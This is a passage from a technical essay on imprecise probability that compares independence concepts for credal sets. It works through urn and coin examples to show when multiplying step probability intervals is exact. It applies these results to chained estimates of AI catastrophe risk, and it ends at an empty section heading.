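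For AI risk, Walley's position looks easier to defend. There is no urn whose contents fix the probability that governments fail to agree, so it is hard to say what the correct distribution would be. When the mechanism is known, though, irrelevance alone gives bounds that are wider than necessary. If someone draws from two separate urns using separate random numbers, the upper bound of 0.678 for matching colours is higher than anything the urns could produce. This matters less for the event that every step happens, since irrelevance gives two reds a range of 0.15 to 0.56, exactly the products of the interval endpoints.

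### Longer chains and the contraction property

A more technical objection, for chains of three or more steps, is that epistemic independence lacks contraction, even when every probability is positive. Contraction means that if $A$ is independent of $B$, and $A$ is independent of $C$ once $B$ is known, then $A$ is independent of $B$ and $C$ together. Ordinary independence has this property, and people rely on it, often without noticing, when they establish independence one link at a time.

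A four-event example by Cozman (2013), in *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, shows what can go wrong. The events $W$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ form a chain, with an interval for each event given the one before. For instance, $Z$ has a probability of 0.7 to 0.8 if $Y$ happens and 0.1 to 0.2 if it doesn't. A group of experts settles on a set of 65 distributions. In this set, each event is epistemically independent of everything before its immediate predecessor, once that predecessor is known. With a single distribution, it would follow that $W$ has no bearing on $Z$ once $X$ is known. In the experts' set it does have a bearing:

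- Given $X$, the lower probability of $Z$ is 0.374.
- Given both $X$ and $W$, it is 0.380.

The tiny difference comes from only one of the 65 distributions, in which the probability of $Z$ depends slightly on the earlier history but stays within its interval. Still, the experts checked every link and did not get the independence they would have expected.

De Bock thinks it is a mistake to treat contraction as an axiom, because contraction would require a person's beliefs about $B$, and their beliefs about $C$ given $B$, to determine their joint beliefs about $B$ and $C$. A single distribution meets this requirement by the chain rule. A credal set can contain further information, such as which probabilities for $B$ go with which probabilities for $C$, and De Bock sees no reason to forbid that.

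He also proves that, in the largest joint set that fits the intervals and the judgements that earlier steps are irrelevant to later ones, once any intermediate step is known, everything before it is irrelevant to everything after it. The proof doesn't use contraction. The result removes most of the practical worry, because Cozman's experts ran into trouble with a smaller set that they had put together by hand. An assessor who keeps the largest set avoids that trouble when going from earlier steps to later ones.

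Backward inference remains a problem because, even in the largest set, learning whether $Z$ happened can change the range for $W$ after $X$ is known. De Cooman and colleagues note that forward inferences are the same under irrelevance as under strong independence, so the two differ only when someone reasons from later events to earlier ones. A chained estimate of a catastrophe runs forward, but someone who uses a late warning sign to judge whether an early step has already happened is reasoning backward and may find their interval wider than expected.

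Revising an estimate can also destroy epistemic independence. Cozman takes two events, each with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5, and forms their independent natural extension. New evidence then shows that the second event has a probability of exactly 4/9. If we update by discarding every distribution that disagrees with this figure, one of those that remain gives the second event a probability of only 0.4 when the first doesn't happen, so the first event has become relevant to the second. We can restore independence by putting the new figure into the original step intervals and rebuilding the joint set, which makes sense if the judgement of independence still stands. Cozman raises this possibility himself.

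Applied work has mostly used strong independence instead. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) acknowledges that there is no single way to combine local credal sets into a joint one, and adopts strong independence as "a practical choice". Chains are still studied in their own right, for example in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025), which approaches them through a special type of lower probability.

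## Strong independence

Strong independence carries the textbook product rule over to credal sets. The assessor pairs every distribution in $K_1$ with every distribution in $K_2$, multiplies each pair as if the two steps were stochastically independent, and adds all weighted averages of the results:

$$K = \mathrm{CH}\{P_1 \times P_2 : P_1 \in K_1,\ P_2 \in K_2\},$$

where CH stands for the convex hull. Couso and colleagues attach four conditions to its use:

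- Each outcome comes from a random experiment with one definite, though unknown, probability distribution.
- That distribution belongs to the given set, $K_1$ for the first experiment and $K_2$ for the second.
- The two experiments are stochastically independent.
- The assessor knows of no relationship between the two distributions that would rule out some of the pairs.

Two separate urns and two separate random numbers meet all four. The first urn has five to eight red balls and the second has three to seven, so there are twenty possible pairs of contents. If the chances of red are $p$ and $q$, the colours match with probability

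$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

The probability of a match is linear in $p$ and in $q$ separately. Its largest and smallest values therefore occur at the ends of the two intervals, which leaves four cases to check. The probability is 0.62 when $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.7$, 0.38 when $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.3$, and 0.5 whenever $p = 0.5$. The same-colour interval is [0.38, 0.62].

Random set independence is a looser model. It fits a case in which the balls of unknown colour stay blank until after two stochastically independent draws. Someone then paints any blank ball that was drawn, using an unknown procedure that may make one ball's colour depend on the other's. This model gives the interval [0.21, 0.79].

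| Model | Probability that the colours match |
|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | 0 to 1 |
| Random set independence | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Epistemic irrelevance, first draw to second | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Epistemic independence | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Strong independence | 0.38 to 0.62 |

### How it relates to epistemic independence

Strong independence implies epistemic independence if every outcome has positive probability. Each member of the joint set is a weighted average of products. Learning that the first ball is red shifts the weights towards products with a high chance of red from the first urn. The resulting distribution for the second ball is still an average of distributions from $K_2$, so it lies in $K_2$ if $K_2$ is convex. Every member of $K_2$ also remains possible, because each one appears in some product. The range for the second ball therefore stays at 0.3 to 0.7, and the same reasoning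 applies to the first ball when the second is observed.

Epistemic independence does not imply strong independence. The joint distribution in 59ths from the previous section gives the colours a higher chance of matching than strong independence allows. Cozman used another counterexample, with two events that each have a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The largest joint set for these events under epistemic independence has six extreme points, and only four of them are products.

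Strong independence implies epistemic independence, as Couso and colleagues state. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) gives the same implication for the one-directional versions of the two concepts. Cozman's lecture notes state the reverse, even though they contain the example above.

Strong independence is also much easier to work with than epistemic independence. It has the contraction property, which epistemic independence lacks, and it produces credal sets with few extreme points. Cozman's chain of four events has seven intervals, and choosing one endpoint from each gives $2^7 = 128$ products, which are all the extreme points. The largest set under epistemic independence has more than six million, by Cozman's count. This convenience probably explains much of the concept's popularity. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) calls it the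 most commonly adopted concept of independence for credal sets.

### The clash with convexity

An average of products is usually not a product. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of the two-member committee, from the first section, one member gave two independent events a probability of 1/3 each and the other gave them 2/3 each. Their averaged opinion gave the two events a joint probability of 5/18, instead of the 1/4 that independence would require.

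The size of the gap follows a simple rule. Suppose one product distribution gives $A$ and $B$ the probabilities $p$ and $q$, another gives them $p'$ and $q'$, and the mixture puts weight $\lambda$ on the first. Then, under the mixture,

$$P(A \cap B) - P(A)\,P(B) = \lambda(1-\lambda)(p-p')(q-q').$$

For Jeffrey's pair this is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac1{36}$, which is the difference between 5/18 and 1/4. The difference is zero only if the two distributions assign the same probability to $A$ or the same probability to $B$.

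De Campos and Moral (2013) prove in *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities*, first published in 1995, that if the steps are independent under every member of a convex set, then at least one step has an exact probability. Suppose two members give $A$ different probabilities. They must then give $B$ the same probability, or their average would not factorize. A third member with a different probability for $B$ would have to give $A$ the same probability as both of them, which is impossible because their probabilities for $A$ differ.

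An assessor who has an interval rather than a single value for both steps therefore can't have a convex set in which every member factorizes. Strict independence, a term Cozman credits to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, requires every member to factorize and gives up convexity. Strong independence keeps the set convex and requires only the extreme points to factorize. Levi saw the conflict early and didn't think it mattered much, because a set and its convex hull give the same lower and upper expectations.

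They can still lead to different choices when there are three or more options. Seidenfeld's principle is that if two events are independent, it is unreasonable to pay to learn about one before choosing between bets on the other. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, give the example of a doctor treating a patient in a Brussels hospital, who should not pay for a report on the weather at the South Pole before choosing a treatment.

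Jeffrey's pair shows how the convex hull can violate the principle. Suppose someone has to bet one unit at even odds, on $B$ or against it. For a fee of 0.05, they can first learn whether $A$ happened, then bet on $B$ if it did and against $B$ if it didn't.

- Under the 1/3 distribution, betting against $B$ is worth 1/3. Paying to learn about $A$ is worth 1/9, less the fee.
- Under the 2/3 distribution, betting on $B$ is worth 1/3, and paying is again worth 1/9, less the fee.
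- Under their average, both plain bets are worth nothing. But $B$ has a probability of 5/9 if $A$ happened and 4/9 if it didn't, so paying is worth 1/9 less the fee, or about 0.06.

Levi's rule for such choices, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. It never permits paying when the set contains only the two original distributions, but it does once their average is added, even though nobody has learned anything that connects $A$ with $B$.

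Levi was also the main champion of convex sets, but in 1992 Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli used his rule to argue for dropping convexity and adopting strict independence. At the time nobody had derived non-convex sets from axioms about a person's preferences, but Seidenfeld and colleagues later did so by considering choices among several options at once. De Bock and de Cooman find that Seidenfeld's principle has very strong consequences, which one could use to argue for E-admissibility. The matter isn't settled, and Van Camp (2026), in *What is a good notion of independence for choice functions?*, lists the refusal to pay as one of three plausible readings of independence, alongside those based on learning and on factorization.

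An estimator who only wants a range for the final probability can ignore this dispute, because taking the convex hull doesn't change the range. The dispute matters to someone who will also use the set to decide whether to pay for research on one step before choosing a policy for another.

### One name for two concepts

Authors use "strong independence" for two conditions. Cozman requires every extreme point of the joint set to factorize. Couso and colleagues also require the set to include the product of every pair of marginal distributions. They call Cozman's condition "independence in the selection". De Campos and Moral number the conditions instead of naming them.

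| Condition on the joint set | Couso and colleagues | De Campos and Moral | Cozman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member factorizes | no separate name | type-1 | strict independence |
| Every extreme point factorizes | independence in the selection | type-2 | strong independence |
| The set is the convex hull of all products | strong independence | type-3 | strong extension |

The type numbers are easy to misread, because Walley's "type-1 product" is the condition in the bottom row, not the top one. De Cooman and Miranda call their betting version of the same condition the "strong product". *Sets of probability distributions, independence, and convexity* (Cozman, 2012) calls strict independence "complete independence".

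The difference between the lower two rows can be large. De Campos and Moral give a set with two extreme points, one where both events are certain and one where both are impossible. Both points factorize, since $1 = 1 \times 1$ and $0 = 0 \times 0$, yet anyone who learns whether one event happened also knows whether the other did. The set passes Cozman's test for strong independence but fails Couso and colleagues' test, because it has no member in which the first event is certain and the second impossible. The bottom row applies when someone has only a list of step intervals, because the intervals alone don't exclude any pair of values within them.

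### Arguments for assuming it

Where the four conditions hold, strong independence describes what the assessor knows. Elsewhere it is harder to defend. Cozman complained that nobody had justified it directly, without starting from stochastic independence. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* motivates it from information theory by requiring zero mutual information between the two variables. But for a single distribution, zero mutual information is equivalent to stochastic independence, so this doesn't answer the complaint.

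**Experts who agree on independence.** Several experts may all think two steps are independent but give different probabilities. Each contributes a product distribution, and the group adds the averages of these distributions, arguing that they don't affect its collective preferences. Cozman rejects this argument because averages do affect choices among several options. In the betting example, neither expert would pay to learn about $A$, but a group that used the convex hull, which includes the averages, could.

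Strong independence also combines one expert's probability for $A$ with another's for $B$. If one expert says 1/3 for both steps and the other says 2/3 for both, each of them gives "$A$ happens and $B$ doesn't" a probability of 2/9, but strong independence gives it a range of 1/9 to 4/9. The group can defend that range only if it thinks one expert could be right about $A$ while the other is right about $B$. Agreeing that the steps are independent doesn't establish this, but it is sometimes a reasonable assumption, for instance when the steps belong to different specialities.

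As the previous section described, epistemic independence can break down when the assessor revises the interval for one step. Serafín Moral and Andrés Cano, and Cozman independently at about the same time, required it to survive every revision compatible with the original intervals. New information might narrow the intervals to single numbers, $a$ for the first step and $b$ for the second. The second step must then have probability $b$ whether or not the first one happens, so the only joint distribution that can remain is the product. Since $a$ and $b$ could have been any admissible values, the original set can contain only products.

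This does derive products from a condition about learning, but it technically yields strict independence. The assessor has to add the averages last, by forming the convex hull after every other step. If an assessor forms the hull for Cozman's two events first, and then discards every member that doesn't match a new figure of 4/9 for the second event, one of the remaining members gives that event a probability of 0.45 if the first happens and 0.44 if it doesn't, so the first event is again relevant to the second.

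Cozman's own version avoids this by revising the extreme points one at a time. Each revision replaces the opinion about earlier steps with any other opinion and keeps the later step's conditional probabilities. He argues that once we know a step's direct causes, our beliefs about the step shouldn't depend on the past or on changes in our beliefs about the past. If epistemic independence must still hold after every such revision, strong independence follows.

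A forecaster can check this requirement. Someone who raised their probability that power-seeking AI systems become feasible from 65% to 95% could ask whether their range for a later step would stay the same, and whether it would also stay the same after any other revision. The argument's weak point is that the forecaster could instead rebuild the joint set from the revised intervals, which is the previous section's remedy. A forecaster willing to do that doesn't need stability, and the argument gives them no reason to move to products.

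**Exchangeability.** In his lecture notes, Cozman tries a different route, which starts from repetition. Imagine an endless sequence of trials of the first step and another of the second. The assessor judges that order doesn't matter, so that shuffling the results within each sequence separately would make no difference to any bet. By an extension of a theorem of Bruno de Finetti's, every distribution that fits this judgement is a mixture over pairs of long-run frequencies, $\theta$ for the first step and $\varphi$ for the second:

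$$P(A \cap B) = \int \theta\,\varphi \; dF(\theta, \varphi).$$

For any one pair of frequencies, the steps are independent. This independence follows from a judgement about order, so the assessor doesn't have to assume it. The distribution $F$ represents an opinion about which pair is correct. If each extreme $F$ in the assessor's set puts all its weight on a single pair, the extreme points of the joint set are products. This happens, for example, if the assessor admits every possible $F$ over a rectangle of pairs.

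This argument comes closest of all these to explaining where the products come from, but it depends on the extra condition on $F$ and on the endless sequences of trials. Cozman concedes that the version with two sequences may be less appealing than his simpler one, in which both steps have the same frequency. It is hard to say what even one such sequence would consist of for an event like the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

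Couso and Moral thought it was enough for strong independence that causally unrelated physical procedures produce the two outcomes. This rules out the three-urn arrangement, in which the first ball determines where the second comes from, but it doesn't rule out knowledge that applies to both procedures. Couso and colleagues describe two urns whose twenty balls are either all red or all white. The draws have no causal connection, yet the first ball reveals the colour of the second. Causal unrelatedness therefore supports the stochastic independence condition but leaves the assessor to check the condition about pairs separately.

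### Steps that can happen only once

The 1999 dispute was about cases with no underlying random mechanism. Walley preferred the epistemic concepts for these cases, while Couso and Moral were still willing to use strong independence. Chained estimates contain some steps with such a mechanism and some without. Engineers can test a pressure switch thousands of times, so it makes sense to say that it has a definite failure rate, which they know only roughly. Strong independence fits if the switch's backup works in a different way and the engineers know of no link between the two failure rates.

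Most steps in an argument like Carlsmith's are different. Whether safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones is largely a question of fact. If it has a definite chance at all, that chance is presumably close to 0 or close to 1, and a range of 30% to 50% is an opinion about which. The range is then not a list of candidates for an unknown chance, which the first two of the four conditions require it to be. As the previous section noted, no urn fixes the chance that governments agree on limits for AI either. Under the conditions that Couso and colleagues set out, these steps fit Walley's view. De Cooman and Miranda tend toward the same view in general, because they find that the independent natural extension has a much more direct justification in terms of betting.

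Couso and Moral's position might be defended without appealing to chances. An assessor could read the interval as the range of exact opinions they might settle on after more thought, and could expect to regard the steps as independent whichever opinions they settled on. Strong independence would then describe their present state quite well. But this reading makes the condition about pairs more demanding, because it requires that further thought could raise the probability of one step to the top of its range while lowering the other to the bottom. Arguments about AI risk often don't work like that. A convincing argument that deceptive systems are hard to detect would probably raise the probabilities of several steps together.

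Strong and epistemic independence give the same range for the probability that both steps happen, which is 0.15 to 0.56 for two reds. They can give different ranges for other questions, such as how likely it is that exactly one of two safeguards fails. If the safeguards' failure probabilities have the same intervals as the urns, strong independence gives 0.38 to 0.62 and epistemic independence gives 0.32 to 0.68. An assessor who can't say what the unknown chances would be can use the epistemic range, which here extends about 0.06 further at each end.

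## When multiplying step intervals is correct

Epistemic irrelevance, epistemic independence and strong independence all give a probability range of 0.15 to 0.56 for two red balls. Multiplying the two lower bounds together and the two upper bounds together gives the same range. This agreement can be proved for any two steps.

Let $A$ have a probability between $l_1$ and $u_1$, and $B$ a probability between $l_2$ and $u_2$, with both lower ends above zero. Suppose $A$ is epistemically irrelevant to $B$. Every distribution $P$ in the joint set satisfies

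$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

The first factor lies between $l_1$ and $u_1$, and irrelevance keeps the second between $l_2$ and $u_2$, so the product lies between $l_1 l_2$ and $u_1 u_2$.

The joint set also reaches both of these values. The irrelevant natural extension contains the distribution in which $A$ and $B$ are stochastically independent with probabilities $l_1$ and $l_2$, and it contains the matching distribution with $u_1$ and $u_2$. So the interval is exact:

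$$\underline{P}(A \cap B) = l_1 l_2, \qquad \overline{P}(A \cap B) = u_1 u_2.$$

The two distributions that reach the ends of the interval are products, so they also belong to the joint set for strong independence. That set lies inside the one for epistemic independence, which lies inside the one for irrelevance. The smallest set reaches both ends and the largest does not go past them, so all three give the same interval. Moving from irrelevance to a stricter concept therefore removes many distributions without narrowing the interval.

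Couso and colleagues state the result for any event that puts one condition on the first outcome and another on the second. For example, the probability of drawing a white ball and then a red one is between $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ and $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. Random set independence gives the same products. In the version with blank balls, two reds are certain only if both drawn balls were already red, which has probability $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Two reds are possible if each drawn ball was either red or blank, which has probability $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$.

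The proof uses only part of the irrelevance judgement, because it doesn't involve the probability of $B$ if $A$ fails. The assessor only has to ask whether their range for $B$ would stay the same after learning that $A$ happened. This removes a difficulty with chains like Carlsmith's, where it makes no sense to ask about a later step if an earlier one has failed.

### Longer chains

For $n$ steps, the chain rule gives one factor per step. If learning that the earlier steps happened leaves each range unchanged, every factor stays within its own step interval, and

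$$\underline{P}(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n) = l_1 l_2 \cdots l_n, \qquad \overline{P}(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n) = u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n.$$

The chain's probability equals the lower bound when all the steps are independent and each is at the lower end of its interval, and it equals the upper bound when they are independent and each is at the upper end. De Cooman and colleagues prove that lower and upper probabilities multiply for any number of variables under both epistemic and strong independence. They also show that this holds for groups of variables. For example, two teams could each assess three steps of a six-step chain, with an interval of 0.7 to 0.9 for each step. Each team would report 0.343 to 0.729, and multiplying the two reports would give 0.118 to 0.531 for the whole chain.

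The final range, 0.118 to 0.531, is wide because each step's upper end is about 1.3 times its lower end, and over six steps that ratio grows to 4.5. A credal set doesn't rank its members, so it can't represent the opinion that a combination is admissible but unlikely, which people often hold about all six steps being at their lowest at once. An assessor who holds that opinion needs a probability distribution over the step probabilities themselves, while one who would rule the combination out altogether knows of a link between the steps. If neither is true, the assessor's judgements imply the full range.

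### Events that extra steps can only make likelier

The three concepts agree on "every step happens" and on any other event that an additional step can bring about but never prevent, such as "at least one step happens" or "at least five of the six happen". The rupture of the pressure tank in the earlier fault tree is another example, because one more component failure can never prevent the rupture.

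The proof works backwards from the last step. *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) traces this kind of backward calculation to Christiaan Huygens, who used it in the seventeenth century to divide the stakes of an unfinished game.

Fix what happened at the first $n-1$ steps. Let $f(1)$ be 1 if the event occurs when the last step happens too, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $f(0)$ be the same for the case where the last step fails. If the last step has probability $q$, the event has probability

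$$q\,f(1) + (1-q)\,f(0) = f(0) + q\,[f(1) - f(0)].$$

An extra step never prevents the event, so the bracket is never negative, and the smallest value comes from setting $q$ to its lower end $l_n$, whatever happened earlier. Irrelevance allows a different $q$ after each history, but varying $q$ can't lower the probability any further.

With the last step's probability fixed at $l_n$, the event has a single probability after each history of the first $n-1$ steps. That probability is an average of $f(1)$ and $f(0)$, with the same weights for every history. Neither $f(1)$ nor $f(0)$ falls when an earlier step happens instead of failing, so their average doesn't fall either. Step $n-1$ is now in the position that step $n$ was in, and by the same argument, its probability is set at its lower end. Continuing back to the first step puts every step at its lower end after every history, and under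 that distribution all the steps are independent. For the largest value, every step is at its upper end instead.

Both extreme distributions are products again, so strong independence, epistemic independence and irrelevance give the same interval. An assessor can find it by doing an ordinary calculation twice, once with all the lower ends and once with all the upper ends. Suppose someone thinks a catastrophe needs at least five of six steps, each with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. At the lower ends the probability is

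$$0.7^6 + 6 \times 0.7^5 \times 0.3 = 0.42,$$

and at the upper ends it is 0.89. Allowing any one step to be missing has raised the range from 0.118–0.531 to 0.42–0.89.

This calculation relies on more of the irrelevance judgement than a plain chain does. It includes histories in which some step failed, so the range for each later step must be the same whether earlier steps failed or succeeded.

A step that can only make the event less likely is not a problem, because the assessor can replace it with its opposite, as with the white ball followed by a red one. Each step needs to affect the event in one direction, whatever the other steps do.

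### Exactly one of two safeguards fails

Some events don't have this property. One is the earlier example in which exactly one of two safeguards fails, where the first fails with probability 0.5 to 0.8 and the second with probability 0.3 to 0.7. A failure of the second safeguard causes this event if the first has held, but prevents it if the first has failed.

The backward calculation then goes differently. To make the event as unlikely as possible, the second safeguard should fail with probability 0.7 if the first has failed, and with probability 0.3 if the first has held. Irrelevance allows both choices at once, which gives a lower probability of 0.30. Strong independence requires a single failure probability for the second safeguard in both cases, and the best it can do is

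$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38.$$

Epistemic independence falls in between, because it also limits what a failure of the second safeguard could reveal about the first.

| Concept | Both fail | At least one fails | Exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | 0 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Random set independence | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.21 to 0.79 |
| Epistemic irrelevance, first to second | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
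| Epistemic independence | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| Strong independence | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.65 to 0.94 | 0.38 to 0.62 |

The last column repeats the figures for matching colours, because each of those intervals is symmetric about 0.5. In the other two columns, every concept except unknown interaction gives the same answer.

The disagreement in the last column tends to be larger when the step intervals are wide. For the two coins that De Bock describes, each with a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4, "exactly one head" can have probability 3/4 under epistemic independence but at most 5/8 under strong independence. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* gives an example with two variables whose intervals are much narrower, 0.4 to 0.5. The lower probability that they take the same value is 1/2 under strong independence and 5/11 without it, a difference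 of less than 0.05.

An analyst would need to choose an independence concept to estimate how often two monitoring systems will disagree, for example if each disagreement triggers an investigation. The choice makes no difference to the estimate of how likely both systems are to miss a problem.

### Revision after an observation

The concepts also give different results when someone learns the outcome of a later step and revises their opinion of an earlier one, as with the three urns. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives a similar case in which the first ball is green with a probability of exactly 0.5. If the assessor judges only that the first colour is irrelevant to the second, seeing a green second ball widens that probability to between 1/3 and 2/3. If the assessor judges the two draws epistemically or strongly independent, it stays at 0.5.

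Strong independence and irrelevance can also disagree when a hidden condition is observed only through indicators. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* considers a hidden condition that may change from one period to the next and produces a reading in each period. In one example, a particular reading in the first period has a probability of 0.625. Once the second period's reading is known, the lower probability of that first reading is 4/7 (0.57) under strong independence and 13/28 (0.46) under irrelevance. The paper also proves that the two concepts agree about the latest state of the hidden condition when the evidence consists of earlier readings.

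### Conditional steps and marginal extension

In all of these results, the assessor gives a range for each step on its own and then judges that the earlier steps wouldn't change it. With conditional steps, the assessor assumes from the start that the earlier steps happened, so doesn't need that judgement. Let $l_i$ and $u_i$ now be the lower and upper ends of the interval for step $i$ given that all the earlier steps happened. For each distribution in the joint set, the chain rule gives the probability that every step happens as a product of conditional probabilities, one from each interval. This product is always between $l_1 \cdots l_n$ and $u_1 \cdots u_n$, however strongly the steps depend on one another.

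Multiplying the step intervals gives the exact interval if the joint set contains one distribution with every conditional probability at its lower end and another with every conditional probability at its upper end. The set contains both if the steps are separately specified, meaning that the assessor allows every combination of values from the conditional intervals.

The assessor from an earlier section gave a probability of 20–50% that an AI system escapes its developer's control, and 30–60% that governments fail to agree on limits. If an escape would frighten governments enough to lower the second range to 20–40%, the probability of both is 4–20%. Multiplying the original ranges would give 6–30%, which is too high at both ends.

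Walley derived the same rule from betting and called the resulting joint model the marginal extension. In the example, the assessor will pay 0.20 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is an escape. They will also pay 0.20 for a ticket that pays 1 if governments fail to agree, with the deal called off unless there is an escape. They can combine the two:

1. They spend 0.04 on a fifth of an escape ticket.
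2. If there is no escape, they lose the 0.04 and the second deal is off.
3. If there is an escape, they receive 0.20, which exactly covers the price of the second ticket.

Anyone who accepts the two separate prices is committed to paying 0.04 for a bet that pays 1 if both events happen and nothing otherwise. This commitment does not depend on judging the events independent.

De Cooman and Zaffalon's *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* states the theorem for two variables. Given a credal set for the first variable, and a credal set for the second after each outcome of the first, there is always a most cautious joint model that fits both, called the marginal extension. To find the lower value of any bet, the assessor finds its lower value after each first outcome, then takes the lower expectation of those values. Equivalently, the assessor can try every combination of a distribution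 for the first variable and a distribution for the second after each outcome, and keep the smallest result. Marginal extension assumes separate specification because it allows every such combination. The irrelevant natural extension is the special case in which the second variable has the same credal set after every first outcome.

*Imprecise probability trees* (2008) extends the theorem to longer sequences and applies it to a chain of conditional steps. Someone flips up to $n$ coins and stops at the first tail. Each coin lands heads with a probability between $\tfrac12 - \delta$ and $\tfrac12 + \delta$. Working back from the last coin gives a lower probability of $(\tfrac12 - \delta)^n$ for getting all heads. With six coins and $\delta = 0.1$, the probability of all heads ranges from 0.4% to 4.7%.

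Flipping stops at the first tail, so each coin needs only one interval, the one that applies if all the earlier coins landed heads. One probability per coin then determines the whole joint distribution. Irrelevance and strong independence give the same probability bounds for every event here, because only one history leads to each step. A risk chain has the same structure if each step is impossible without the one before it.

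*A study of imprecise Markov chains* (2014) adds that the possible probabilities of the final event fill the whole interval between the lower and upper bounds. Each way of choosing one admissible distribution at every branching point of the tree gives one of these probabilities.

The rule doesn't depend on what a credal set represents, a question on which Walley disagreed with Couso and Moral. *Imprecise probability trees* derives it from bets, without assuming that a correct distribution exists. *A Recursive Algorithm for Computing Inferences in Imprecise Markov Chains* (2019) obtains the corresponding result from sets of ordinary probability distributions. An analyst can therefore multiply conditional intervals whether or not they think there is a true probability that governments will fail to agree.

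Each conditional range in the chain must be the one the assessor gives now, supposing only that the earlier steps happen. Marginal extension uses the prices a person would accept today for bets that are called off unless those steps happen. *Imprecise probability trees* distinguishes these from the prices the person will accept once the steps have happened, and says it is far from obvious that the two should be related. After a real escape, for example, the assessor would know how it happened and how the public reacted, and their range could be very different.

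The same paper has an example in which recombining conditional ranges loses information. An urn contains red, green and blue balls, and a person gives each colour a lower probability of 1/4. A colour-blind observer can identify blue but can't tell red from green. "Not blue" has a lower probability of 1/2, and green has a lower probability of 1/3 given that the ball isn't blue. Their product is 1/6, which is below the person's lower probability of 1/4 for green. No distribution in the set attains both minimums, so the product is too cautious. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) uses the term dynamic consistency for the requirement that a joint model equal the marginal extension of its parts. This person's model fails the requirement, although it contains no contradiction.

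### Which formula to use

An assessor may make a weaker assumption than irrelevance, for instance that earlier steps never make a later one less likely. Each factor in the chain rule is then at least as large as that step's own lower probability, so the product of the lower ends is still a valid lower bound. The upper bound is the smallest of the upper ends, as under unknown interaction. For two red balls, this gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.70.

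The table covers the event that every step happens. "Product" means the product of the lower ends to the product of the upper ends.

| How the assessor gave the intervals | Judgement about dependence | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step on its own | None | Fréchet bounds | Exact |
| Each step on its own | None | Product | Wrong: can leave out possible values |
| Each step on its own | Earlier steps never make a later one less likely | Product of lower ends to smallest upper end | Exact |
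| Each step on its own | Earlier steps leave later ranges unchanged, and steps are separately specified | Product | Exact |
| Each step supposing all earlier ones | Steps are separately specified | Product | Exact |
| Each step supposing all earlier ones | Some combinations of step probabilities are ruled out | Product | Contains the true range, but may be too wide |

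## Step probabilities that move together across the set

When the assessor can rule out some combinations of step probabilities, the chain's true range can be far narrower than the product of the step intervals. Couso and colleagues show this with a variant of their two-urn example. Three balls in the first urn and four in the second are still of unknown colour, but the assessor now knows that all seven are the same colour.

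That leaves two cases. If the unknown balls are red, the first urn has eight red balls and the second has seven. If they are white, the first has five red balls and the second has three. The two draws are stochastically independent in both cases, and the step intervals are still 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.3 to 0.7. The probability of drawing white and then red is $0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.14$ if the unknown balls are red and $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ if they are white.

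| Event | Unknown balls share a colour | Every combination allowed |
|---|---|---|
| White, then red | 0.14 to 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
| Red, then white | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Both red | 0.15 to 0.56 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Both white | 0.06 to 0.35 | 0.06 to 0.35 |
| Same colour | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.62 |

Knowing about the shared colour almost settles the probability of "white, then red" and does nothing at all for "both red".

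Each extreme point is a product, so these urns satisfy what Couso and colleagues call independence in the selection. They do not satisfy strong independence, because the assessor's knowledge has ruled out some of the products.

To find such a link, the assessor has to ask about the probabilities rather than the outcomes. If they learned that the first urn's probability of red was 0.8, their range for the second urn's would shrink to the single value 0.7.

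### Same direction, opposite direction

The previous section showed that the product interval is exact if the joint set contains one combination with every step at its lower end and another with every step at its upper end. If one of these is missing and no lower end is zero, the product interval is too wide at that end. When the step probabilities rise and fall together, the set contains both combinations, so the product interval for "both red" is exact. "White, then red" is also a conjunction, but as the number of red balls grows, its first step becomes less likely and its second more likely, and these changes nearly cancel in the product.

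Cancellation can greatly narrow the interval for a longer chain. If six steps each have a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, the product interval is 0.118 to 0.531. Suppose the assessor knows that three of the steps share one probability $p$ and the other three share the probability $1.6 - p$, so that one group is at 0.9 when the other is at 0.7. The chain's probability is then $[p(1.6-p)]^3$, which only varies from 0.250 to 0.262. The maximum occurs when every step is at 0.8, so when steps move in opposite directions, it isn't enough to check the ends of their intervals.

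The probabilities of conditional steps can also move together. Someone might be unsure how early dangerous behaviour in AI systems will become visible. If it shows early, there may be many expensive accidents but also time to correct the problem, so they would give 0.8 to Carlsmith's fourth premise (a trillion dollars of damage) and 0.2 to his fifth (permanent disempowerment, given that damage). If it shows late, they would give 0.3 and 0.5. The probability of both premises together is then 0.16 in the early case and 0.15 in the late case. Multiplying the step ranges gives 0.06 to 0.40, which is much wider because each endpoint combines a probability from one case with a probability from the other.

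### Two runs of the same experiment

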